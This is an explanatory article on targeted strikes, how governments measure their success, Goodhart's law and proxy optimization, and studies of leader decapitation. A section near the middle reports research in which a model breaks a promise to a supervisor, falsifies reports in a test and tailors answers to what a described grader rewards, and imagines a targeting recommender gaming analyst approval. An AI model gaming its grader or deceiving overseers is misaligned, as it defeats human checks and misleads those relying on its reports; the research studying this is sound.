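# Measurable targets and strategic objectives in targeted strikes

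## Targeted strikes, their aims and how success is counted

A targeted killing is the planned killing of a particular person, or of people picked for their role, by a state that does not hold them in custody. The United States and Israel have killed militant leaders and fighters this way for more than two decades, mostly from the air. A government can count strikes launched, people killed and names crossed off a list, often within days. Its strategic objective is the political condition it hopes the campaign will bring about, such as a lasting drop in violence or a settlement. These results, however, take years to appear and have many other causes. Researchers disagree about how often the killings achieve the objective, in large part because they measure different things.

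### What the terms cover

Writers who define targeted killing differ in how much they assume about the person killed. Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of unlawful executions until 2010, based his definition on intent, describing premeditated and deliberate lethal force by a state or its agents in *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process* (2010). DePetris (2022), in *Reevaluating U.S. targeted killing policy*, writes of force against a "specific combatant", which assumes that the person was a fighter, though this is often disputed in practice.

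Decapitation is the killing or capture of an armed group's leader or leaders, so the term describes the target. A drone strike is a missile or bomb attack from a remotely piloted aircraft, so that term describes only the weapon. The missile strike that killed al-Qaeda's leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on a Kabul balcony at the end of July 2022 was both a decapitation and a drone strike. US commandos killed his predecessor, Osama bin Laden, in a ground raid, which was a decapitation without a drone strike. Zimmerman (2023) recounts in *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* that US drones have also fired on positions of the Somali militant group al-Shabaab to protect Somali troops, without targeting a particular person. A study of drone strikes and a study of leader killings can therefore cover different events, even in the same country and year.

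In some strikes the attacker knows the target's name. In signature strikes, the attacker does not know who the people are and fires because their behaviour fits a pattern that analysts associate with militants. Zimmerman dates the first signature strikes to Pakistan in 2008 and wrote in 2023 that the United States had largely given them up. Success is harder to count after a signature strike than after a strike on a named man, because there is no particular person whose death someone could try to confirm, and the pattern that justified the attack may be the only evidence that the dead were militants.

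The number of strikes also rose. By DePetris's figures, the Bush administration carried out 61 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and the Obama administration carried out 586. Leaders were a small fraction of the people US strikes killed.

### The aims governments have given

US strategy documents have used much the same verbs for twenty years. In 2003, the Bush administration promised action that would "initially disrupt, over time degrade, and ultimately destroy" terrorist organizations (White House, *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*). The Obama administration's version in 2011 was "Disrupt, Degrade, Dismantle, and Defeat" (White House, *National Strategy for Counterterrorism*). In 2018, the first Trump administration added a promise to "deter emerging threats" (White House, *National Strategy for Counterterrorism of the United States of America*).

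President Trump signed the current US counterterrorism strategy in May 2026. Holmer (2026), in *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, quotes its overarching goal as "crush the threat" and finds no prevention policy in it. *The 2026 US Counterterrorism Strategy*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, lists three functions: finding plots before anyone carries them out, cutting off arms, money and recruits, and destroying the networks. Drug cartels are now the first priority. According to Small Wars Journal's *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026), the White House counterterrorism director, Sebastian Gorka, said the aim was to incapacitate cartels until they could no longer bring drugs, members or trafficked people into the United States.

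Governments have also hoped a killing would push an enemy towards talks. After a US drone killed the Taliban leader Akhtar Mansour in 2016, President Obama urged the Taliban to join peace negotiations, which he said Mansour had rejected.

These aims require different evidence. A few quiet weeks may be enough to show disruption. Degradation is harder to show because it depends on how fast a group recovers as well as how fast it loses people. In 2011 the White House wanted to wear down al-Qaeda's leadership "at a pace faster than the group is able to recover", but a count of dead commanders measures only the losses. Showing defeat takes years in which the group does not return. Deterrence produces almost no direct evidence because it succeeds when nobody attempts an attack.

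Seeking a settlement can conflict with the other aims. A settlement needs someone on the other side who can sign it and make the fighters comply. A commentary in Good Authority, a political science site, points out that killing leaders may reduce a group's violence for a while but also loosen its chain of command, which makes an agreement harder to reach. The strike would then count as a successful disruption even though it set back a settlement.

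Two critics with different politics think that modest aims have displaced ambitious ones. Zimmerman, who wants al-Qaeda and the Islamic State defeated, argues that cheap and precise strikes led the United States to settle for managing the threat. DePetris, who wants fewer strikes, describes a "self-reinforcing hunt for targets" that favours short-term results. Neither proves that drones caused this change, and public fatigue with ground wars would explain some of it.

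### From political objective to damage report

In the 2018 strategy, the White House set out the top three levels of the chain from aims to strikes. The highest were "end states", such as an end to the terrorist threat to the United States. Next came "strategic objectives", such as a sharp drop in terrorists' capacity to attack, and then "lines of effort", the means. Commanders and intelligence agencies then turn a line of effort into a list of targets, carry out strikes and report what they hit. At every step somebody has to judge how the work is going, and there is usually a number they can use to do so.

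| Link in the chain | What the state wants | What it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Political objective | Safety from attack, or a settled war | Attacks and deaths in a given period |
| Campaign goal | A group less able to attack | Leaders still at large, known plots |
| Target list | The people the group can least afford to lose | Names listed and names crossed off |
| Strike | The right person dead and nobody else | Strikes launched, hours from approval to launch |
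| Damage report | Lasting loss of function in the group | Bodies, vehicles and buildings on video |

Each entry in the last column is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The proxies get easier to count towards the bottom of the table, and each depends on an assumption about the link above it. Removing people on a target list weakens a group only if the group cannot replace them. In 2003 the White House wrote that losing their leaders could make many organizations collapse, but conceded that some could promote new ones. Strikes can only target the people on the list who can be found, and the easiest to find may not be the ones who matter most. US military doctrine on battle damage assessment reflects the last gap by separating physical damage from loss of function, and both from the effect on the enemy's wider system. Camera footage can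 show physical damage within minutes, but assessing the other two may take months of intelligence work.

The 2003 strategy also shows how easily activity can be mistaken for results. It says that "the more frequently and relentlessly we strike the terrorists", the more effective the effort would be. This meant using all the tools of statecraft, not only bombs. Yet the stated goal was that people could live free of fear from terrorist attacks, and the frequency of strikes does not measure that. Officials later acknowledged this gap. By 2011 the White House was warning that some tactical successes do harm at the strategic level, and in 2018 it wrote that the country must "do more than merely kill or capture terrorists".

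In *Trump's War on ISIS Is Failing, No Matter How Gorka Spins It*, Turse (2026) retells Gorka's account of a strike in Somalia. Eight days into Trump's second term, aides gave the president a one-page intelligence summary about an Islamic State leader, and he ticked the "go box" on the orders. Less than thirty hours later, Gorka watched on screens in the White House as the man, in his words, "just disappears from the earth". For the people in the room the operation was complete, but Turse reports that terrorist attacks in Somalia were rising in 2026 while Gorka was celebrating the campaign's success.

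### Performance and effectiveness

Military planners distinguish between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows whether the task was done, which in the Somali case means whether the strike killed the man in the summary. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the task brought about the intended condition, for instance whether the Islamic State in Somalia carried out fewer attacks over the following year.

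The second kind, measures of effectiveness, is better but still a proxy. Attacks may fall because a group has lost its planners, or because it is saving its strength or has moved across a border. These measures can also show a change without showing its cause. DePetris notes that there were up to three times as many Islamist terrorist groups as before the September 2001 attacks. That figure counts against any claim of final victory, but it cannot show what effect the strikes had, because nobody knows how many groups there would have been without them.

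### Goodhart's law

A proxy that is a fair guide while people only observe it can become a poor one once they act on it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how central banks in the early 1970s looked for quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets. In most cases, the relationship then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

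Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once it is used as a target. This happens through proxy optimization, which is choosing actions because they raise the proxy, whether or not they serve the goal. It can happen without cheating, though people do cheat. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some English hospitals with a target for emergency waiting times cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room or left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were.

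With targeted strikes the pressure comes from two sides. A unit that answers for its number of kills has reason to prefer targets it can reach quickly, and to read doubtful evidence as a hit. The armed group changes as well. Zimmerman notes that al-Qaeda spread authority among more people and that the Islamic State made succession routine, both of which reduce the damage from losing any one leader. A dead commander may have meant a good deal about a group's strength in the first year of a campaign and much less in the tenth. The count itself would look the same. (The mathematics of how selection by a score does this comes in the next section.)

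### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Governments strike when and where violence is high, or when they expect it to rise. This makes it hard to judge a strike's effect by comparing violence before and after it, because violence also influences the decision to strike. Social scientists call this problem reverse causality.

Strikes tend to occur when and where violence is high or expected, which can bias estimates of their effect in either direction. Suppose a valley normally sees ten attacks a month. Attacks jump to thirty, drone strikes begin, and the next month there are fifteen attacks. The strikes look like a success, though the surge might have subsided anyway. Now suppose that intelligence officers hear of a coming offensive and order strikes just before it. Attacks rise from ten to thirty, and the strikes seem to have provoked them, even if they prevented another twenty. Comparing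 districts has the same problem, because those with many strikes will tend to be more violent than those with none, since that is where the militants are.

Outside events also make the effect of strikes harder to measure. DePetris attributes the end of US strikes in Pakistan in 2018 to the winding down of the war in Afghanistan. That could itself alter militant violence, and anyone who simply compared one year with another would attribute any resulting change to the drones.

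Researchers have three main ways round this, and each rests on an assumption that a reader can question.

A hit-or-miss design compares what follows strikes that killed their target with what follows strikes that failed to. A US strike on the compound of the Taliban leader Mohammad Omar in October 2001 failed to kill him, while another strike the next month killed al-Qaeda's military chief, Mohammed Atef. With enough such cases, researchers can compare leaders whom a state had already decided to kill and whose survival depended heavily on luck. The comparison is misleading if careful leaders of strong groups are also harder to hit, or if failed attempts go unrecorded. It also measures only what the death adds to the effects of the attempt, because fear among the survivors or anger over dead bystanders can follow a miss too.

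Researchers can estimate the effect of strikes by comparing the change in attacks in areas with strikes to the change over the same months in areas without them. If attacks fall from thirty to twenty a month in the first group and from twenty-four to eighteen in the second, the estimated effect of the strikes is four fewer attacks a month, not ten. This assumes that attacks would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the strikes. Fighters fleeing from one group of areas to the other also makes the comparison unreliable.

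Cloud and high wind can keep drones from finding a target or firing, so some weeks have fewer strikes for reasons unconnected to the militants' plans. Researchers can check whether violence differs in those weeks. Statisticians call weather used this way an instrumental variable. The method works only if the weather affects violence through the strikes alone, and bad weather may also keep militants at home.

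All three methods address what caused a change, but the researcher still has to choose which change to look for and how long to wait. According to the commentary in Good Authority, measuring a strike's effect after a day, a month or a year can lead to different verdicts, and another question is what the alternative was. Arrests and night raids are the natural comparison, but states often use drones against people they could not reach with a raid.

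## When selecting by a score stops serving the goal

Some measures keep working after people adopt them as targets, although Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law allows no exceptions. Whether a measure keeps working depends largely on how big its rare errors can get and whether those errors are related to the goal. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked this out for simple cases, and a list of people ranked for a strike has the same basic structure as the lists in their models.

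### Goal, measure and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, begin with a large set of options. Each has a true value G, which may be impossible to observe, and a measured value M, which people use to choose. The discrepancy ξ is the difference between the two, so M = G + ξ. On a target list, the options are the people a state might strike, G is how much violence a person's death would prevent, and M is the score in that person's file.

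Optimization here means keeping only the options with M above some threshold m, then raising m. As m rises, the average G of the remaining options may rise or fall, and so may the correlation between G and M among them. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and near zero, a higher score no longer indicates a higher true value. A measure can correlate strongly with the goal across the whole list but not at all among the top few names.

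Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use these two quantities to define four outcomes.

| Goodhart effect | Average G of the selected options as m rises | Correlation of G and M among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Climbs to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Climbs to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
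| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

In the benign case the score can no longer rank the people at the top, but they are all good choices anyway.

In their 2024 paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among the top options is close to zero and strong when it turns negative, so some cases they count as strong are only weak by the 2025 definitions. Majka and El-Mhamdi set up their model with G = M + ξ, but their results rely on M = G + ξ, as in the 2024 paper.

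### Why the tail of the errors matters

The tail of a distribution describes how fast extreme values become rare. Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is twice as tall as average. Wealth has a heavy tail, and one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a town combined.

A hypothetical list contains 1,000 people a state might strike. Their true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Each person's score equals their true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

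A target who scores m is then worth m/2 on average, because value and error have identical distributions and add up to m. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be around 46, and the man who has it will be worth about 23. The most valuable man on the list is worth about 32 and is probably somebody else. Anyone who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the top targets by a factor of two. This outcome is benign because the ranking still helps. The top 100 names have an average value of about 12, and the top ten about 19.

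If the errors change for ten of the thousand people, so that a shared phone or a mistaken identity adds between 100 and 5,000 points to their scores regardless of their value, those ten take the first ten places, because nobody else scores much above 46. They are effectively a random draw from the list, so their average value is 0. The top 100 names still average between 11 and 12, because 90 of them were selected on ordinary scores. Cutting the list from 100 names to ten therefore removes the whole benefit of scoring, even though the top scores are higher than before.

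Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. If the error is independent of the value and has a heavy tail, and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average value of the selected options approaches the population average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic, although it means only that extreme selection does no better than no selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options instead grows without limit.

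How well scoring works depends on whether the value or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both tails are heavy but the value's is heavier, the correlation between score and value at the top of the list approaches 1. Scoring would therefore work well in a group where a few leaders matter far more than everyone else, even if analysts sometimes made large mistakes, but it would work badly in a group of roughly interchangeable commanders.

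The benefit of selection can also disappear, rather than level off, as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1 and add errors that follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rises, the average goal first improves, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. During the drop, score and goal are negatively correlated among the selected options. An option of low value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a higher minimum also tend to exceed it by more, so the worst options can end up with the best scores.

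Calculations suggest that even an excellent measure may be unreliable for picking only the highest-scoring options. With thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal across all options, picking fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are a rough warning, since in another case selection becomes counterproductive only when it is far more extreme.

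Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the value, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems to be false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases. When value and error are both normally distributed and the value varies more than the error, the outcome stays benign even if the two are related. In the other case, the errors have a heavy tail and the largest ones tend to fall on the options with the least value. The average value of the selected options then sinks towards its minimum, which is the strong outcome. Oddly, it sinks faster when the tail is somewhat lighter.

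The errors in scores used to build target lists could easily depend on how important each person is. Suppose that drivers and couriers make many calls while senior planners stay off the phone. A score that relies on phone contacts would overrate the drivers and couriers most, although they matter least.

### A campaign that runs past its best point

Ranking a fixed list leaves out how the strikes change the conflict. Suppose, in another invented example, that the nth strike of a campaign averts 5 − 0.1n attacks, after subtracting any it provokes. This could happen if planners hit the most important people first and each strike caused about the same anger and recruitment. After N strikes, the campaign has averted a total of 5N − 0.05N(N + 1) attacks.

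| Strikes so far | Attacks averted by the latest strike | Total attacks averted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 122.5 |
| 75 | −2.5 | 90 |
| 100 | −5 | −5 |

The total peaks at the 50th strike and has gone by the 99th. The strike count goes up by one every time.

After 75 strikes, the campaign has averted 90 attacks, or 1.2 per strike, so an evaluator would be right to conclude that it has reduced violence. But it would have averted 32.5 more if it had stopped at 50, because the last 25 strikes made things worse. Knowing that a campaign has helped overall is therefore not enough to tell whether the next strike will help, and here the two answers differ for almost half the campaign.

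### Four routes to divergence

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal when people select by it. These often occur together but call for different remedies.

Selecting on error is the simplest case, and it affects every inexact measure. Choosing high scores also means choosing large upward errors, as the man with 46 points shows. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that Bayesian statistics can mostly deal with the problem. For the invented list, that means halving every score, which leaves the order unchanged, so the same people stay at the top. The correction alters the order only if some scores are more reliable than others.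 If one man scores 60 on thin intelligence, with an error variance three times the variance of true value, and another scores 40 on ordinary intelligence, their expected values are 15 and 20, so the man with the lower score should rank higher.

A measure may also be accurate only within the range where people first checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. This is the extremal route, and the invented campaign contains an example. The first 20 strikes avert 79 attacks, or about four each. A planner who drew a straight line through those results would expect nearly 400 averted attacks by the 100th strike, but the true total is slightly negative. Better statistics on the early strikes would not help much, because the data that would show the later decline do not exist yet. *Embedded Agency* also calls this kind of failure harder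 to anticipate than selection on error.

Selecting by a score can fail for a causal reason, when it changes a symptom without changing what produces it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training language models against learned scores, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. For an armed group, the symptom might be phone traffic. If commanders call each other more often before an offensive, traffic predicts attacks. Killing the people who make the calls will reduce the traffic, but it may leave the plan, the weapons and most of the fighters in place.

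In the adversarial case, someone else adapts to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. Subordinates who earn points for hits have a similar opportunity to game the score. An opponent can also adapt, even though the scorekeepers offer it no reward. If an armed group works out that heavy phone use draws strikes, it can give its busiest phone to someone it considers expendable.

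This last trick is worse than ordinary noise because it puts the largest errors on the least valuable people, much as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether attackers could deliberately thicken the tail of the error distribution by planting data.

Ill will isn't necessary, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually shift the user's taste. The measure used a wrong estimate of how strongly the taste would drift, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across the candidate algorithms. Out of 100,000 candidates, the best one scored 56,539 on the goal. The candidate with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal. They reasonably present this as a suggestive toy model, but it shows that a respectable overall correlation guarantees little once the system changes what it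 acts on.

### Stopping early

If a measure works up to a point, an obvious remedy is to stop optimizing for it at that point. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied how to find that point in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward designers specify is usually a proxy for what they want.

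Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. For each world, they drew a true reward and a series of proxies at increasing distance from it, then trained agents on the proxies with more and more optimization. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and did not fall in the rest.

In their geometric explanation, each way the agent could behave is a point in a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy are two directions in that space. As long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a step in the direction of the proxy also gains some true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to slide along it. From there, the direction that most increases the proxy may reduce the true reward. This becomes more likely the wider the angle and the longer the training.

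The remedy requires designers to set an upper limit on the angle, in effect stating how wrong the proxy could be. Training stops once the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below a level that depends on this limit. With a correct limit, the method prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It tends to stop training too soon because it has to guard against every true reward that the limit allows, including many that would have kept rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy is further from the goal than the designers assumed.

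A stopping rule is even harder to apply to a military campaign, partly because a strike count rises by one with every strike and so never shows the slowdown this method relies on.

A more recent result concerns limiting the agent's abilities instead of its training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximizing a proxy, unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. With any amount of detail, however, some proxy exists that a sufficiently limited agent can use to improve on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It establishes that a safe middle range of ability exists but does not locate it.

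Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy fails. They also think it plausible that strong optimization of general-purpose AI harms the true goal by default. The first claim is better supported, because anyone who could calculate where the proxy fails would already know most of what it was meant to measure. The evidence for the second is more mixed. Most of the runs by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in performance on the true goal, and Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open language-model graders mostly looked light-tailed. Both sets of experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026.

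### Models that learn to please their grader

A trained system can also learn about its grader, meaning whatever scores its output. In 2026 researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it has learned about what its grader rewards. Such a model is difficult to detect because it acts like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with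 the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the grader's influence grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The grader's influence also grew over trivial choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, although this growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the influence of either side changed much less during training.

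*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training on invented documents could have had side effects. People also disagree about how far it extends to everyday use. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model which constantly sought reward would be far more annoying and less useful than the ones people work with. A reply on the same page disputes this from experience. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking can vary with the situation and may be strongest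 where a task resembles graded training, which would be consistent with both impressions.

A targeting system could be in that situation all the time. Suppose a military trains a model to recommend targets and rewards it whenever an analyst approves one. Approval is a proxy for a sound recommendation. Analysts under time pressure are likely to approve files that look complete and resemble earlier cases, and a reward-seeking recommender would learn to produce such files. Its approval rate would rise, and commanders would probably see that as improvement. If the analysts stopped checking some item, such as whether a phone had changed hands, the recommender might stop getting it right.

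The human check would be a much weaker test, because the system had been trained to pass it. As Højmark and colleagues point out about safety evaluations, a good score no longer distinguishes a model that does the right thing from one that does what the grader rewards. The remedy would have to include evidence that the training never rewarded, such as later investigation of a random sample of files.

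This can also go wrong without reward-seeking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a toy simulation in which a trait that earned no reward but tended to accompany rewarded actions still spread during training. In a recommender, the trait might be confident wording or a preference for districts with good surveillance coverage. Such a habit could grow even if the model had no internal representation of the analyst.

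It is unclear how likely a specialised recommender is to become reward-seeking in the full sense. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that works through another toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, a system trained only to rank targets might be less prone to it than one adapted from a general-purpose model. All of this is inferred from coding tasks and simulations, not from observing a targeting system at work.

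### What the mathematics leaves open about war

None of these results includes evidence about armed groups. The theorems assume a known distribution of errors, which somebody would have to estimate for a target list. Investigators can sometimes establish afterwards that a man killed in a strike had been misidentified. They cannot observe how much violence would have occurred if he had lived, so even a careful audit of identities would leave most of the discrepancy between the score and the goal unmeasured.

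The models also assume a single goal, G, but a government's aims can conflict. The same list could show a benign effect for one aim and a strong one for the other, and mathematics is no help in choosing between the aims.

On a real list, each strike also changes the value of the remaining names. Killing a commander can make his deputy more important, or make the whole network less dangerous. The theorems about selection leave this out. The invented campaign includes it, but its figure of 5 − 0.1n is an assumption not based on data.

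The curve could just as well bend the other way. If a group fails only once it loses leaders faster than it can replace them, early strikes achieve little, later ones achieve more and more, and stopping at the 50th would be a mistake. Goodhart's law is compatible with both curves, so researchers have to look at what armed groups did after losing people to tell which one applies.

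## Comparisons of armed groups that lost a leader with groups that did not

Political scientists have compared hundreds of armed groups to find out whether losing a leader shortens a group's life. Their raw totals point in opposite directions. Jenna Jordan collected 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a state killed or arrested leaders of terrorist groups. As she reports in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death* (2011), 53% of the groups that lost leaders fell apart, against 70% of the groups that never lost one. Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), followed 207 groups that were active between 1970 and 2008. His table shows that 93 of the 131 groups that lost a top leader had ended by 2008, or 71%, against 44 of the other 76, or 58%. (His text gives a slightly lower total of ended groups.)

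Jordan concluded that killing or arresting leaders is ineffective and sometimes helps the group, while Price concluded that it significantly shortens a group's life. Neither pair of percentages can show which conclusion is right, because both leave out when each group lost its leader.

### Living long enough to lose a leader

Suppose that losing a leader has no effect on whether an armed group survives. Of 100 groups, fifty are weak and collapse within a year, before any state finds their leaders. The other fifty last for decades, and states eventually catch the leaders of forty of them. Half of those forty, and half of the remaining ten, end for unrelated reasons. In total, 50% of the groups that lost a leader have ended, compared with 55 of the 60 that did not, or 92%. Losing a leader therefore appears to help groups survive, even though it had no effect.

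This distortion could affect Jordan's overall comparison. She also compared groups of similar age, which reduces the problem, and still found that groups under twenty years old collapsed slightly less often if they had lost a leader.

Price used a survival model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For each year, it estimates the rate at which surviving groups end. A group counts as unaffected until it loses its leader and as affected afterwards, so the years before the loss are not counted as survival after it.

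By this method, groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. The range comes from three assumptions about how long the damage lasts: the year of the loss only, two years, or the rest of the group's life. But only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

The effect also weakens with time. In one version of the model, the multiplier is e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is time in years. It starts at 8.8 and falls to 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price says that the effect halves in ten years and may be gone by about twenty. His formula does not reach 1, meaning no effect, until about thirty years, so his caution presumably reflects the margin of error, which is wide because few groups get that old. He describes the decline sometimes by the group's age and sometimes by the years since it lost its leader. If age matters,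 a government gains more by striking groups while they are young, but if groups recover over the years after losing a leader, the gain from any strike is temporary.

Bias can also run in the other direction. A government with many informers in a failing group will find its leader easily, and the group may then end for the same reasons he was easy to find. Price checked this with leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which no government arranged. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as others. This supports the idea that leaders matter, but it rests on fewer than twenty deaths and falls just short of statistical significance. The multiplier is also lower than any of his main estimates for killing or capture, so those estimates may partly reflect the government's other efforts against the group.

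Groups also ended sooner after their leader resigned or was expelled by members, and Price could not distinguish these effects statistically from those of killing or capture. He infers that a state could hasten a group's end by stirring up internal rivalries. However, his count of other departures includes leaders who accepted a ceasefire and entered politics, and a group whose leader does that may already be ending.

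### Why some groups replace their leaders easily

Price and Jordan also disagree about what kind of organisation a terrorist group is. Price argues that leaders matter more and are harder to replace in terrorist groups than in companies, because terrorist groups are violent, secret and held together by belief. Writing down procedures would help a successor, but it would also help the police. Leaders who fear a coup also have a reason not to train a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Maoist insurgency Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to command in his absence.

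Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) sets out a theory of organizational resilience, a group's capacity to survive the loss of its leaders. Older and larger groups tend to develop a bureaucracy, with separate departments, rules and a known line of succession. Groups with popular support can replace people and money. Her later book, *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), adds ideology as a third source of resilience. A religious or separatist cause usually exists in the community before the leader takes it up, whereas a small revolutionary group may depend on one person's version of the doctrine.

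Her 2009 results fit this theory. Groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader, and groups over forty never did. Removing leaders rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members. Price also found that age protects groups, but size made no difference in his data, whether or not the group had lost a leader. Both researchers relied on rough estimates of membership because secret organisations do not publish their numbers.

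Jordan and Price appear to contradict each other on religion. Jordan found religious groups hard to destabilise by removing leaders. Price found that religious groups were about 77% less likely to end than nationalist ones in general, but almost five times as likely to end once they had lost a leader. The second figure probably overstates the contrast. Price's model multiplies the general effect of being religious by an extra effect that applies after the loss of a leader. If "almost five times" is the extra effect alone, the combined effect is about 0.23 × 5 = 1.15, and religious and nationalist groups that have lost a leader are about equally likely to end. His table is consistent with this reading, since 17 of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader had ended, against 23 of the 36 nationalist ones. Losing a leader would then remove religious groups' usual advantage in survival without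 making them especially fragile.

The Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda does not fit Price's theory well. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, her published reply to Price and Patrick Johnston, points out that captured documents show the branch building a bureaucracy despite the risk to its security. Craig Whiteside, a former US Army officer who studies the Islamic State, goes further in *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Jordan's book. He argues that the US air strike that killed the branch's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006 removed a divisive foreigner and opened the way for a little-known Iraqi administrator. The group then drew up rules for choosing leaders and declared itself the Islamic State of Iraq within months. Later leaders also died, and each time a successor with the required credentials took over.

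Price excludes drug cartels from his argument because, although they are violent and secret, they exist to make money, which attracts new leaders quickly. The killing of Pablo Escobar in 1993 did not seriously damage the cocaine industry, and a leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection found that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. Price's study, the most favourable on groups' survival, therefore gives no reason to expect similar results against cartels, the first priority of the 2026 US strategy.

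### Hits and misses in ninety campaigns

Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work* (2012), studied wars between governments and guerrillas. He objected that earlier researchers had looked only at cases where the state succeeded in killing or capturing the leader, and that states often do so at turning points, when a war may already be going well or badly. He therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones. From news reports he collected 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leader of an insurgency, 46 of them successful, and matched them to 90 campaigns fought between 1975 and 2003. He left out rumoured plots and operations in which the leader escaped before anyone attacked.

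Johnston uses the case of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa to show how much such attempts depend on luck. In 1916, US agents infiltrated Villa's camp and poisoned his coffee, but he reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Johnston also checked whether successful and failed attempts happened in similar countries and terrain. They did on most measures, although countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations.

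Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. With the usual margin of error, the first effect is between 12 and 43 points and the second is between 18 and 46.

The second effect is larger than the first because wars that ended in some other way, such as a compromise or a rebel victory, were about five points less common after a hit. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. If it is real, removing leaders wins some wars outright but makes a negotiated end slightly less likely, which matters to a government that wants a settlement.

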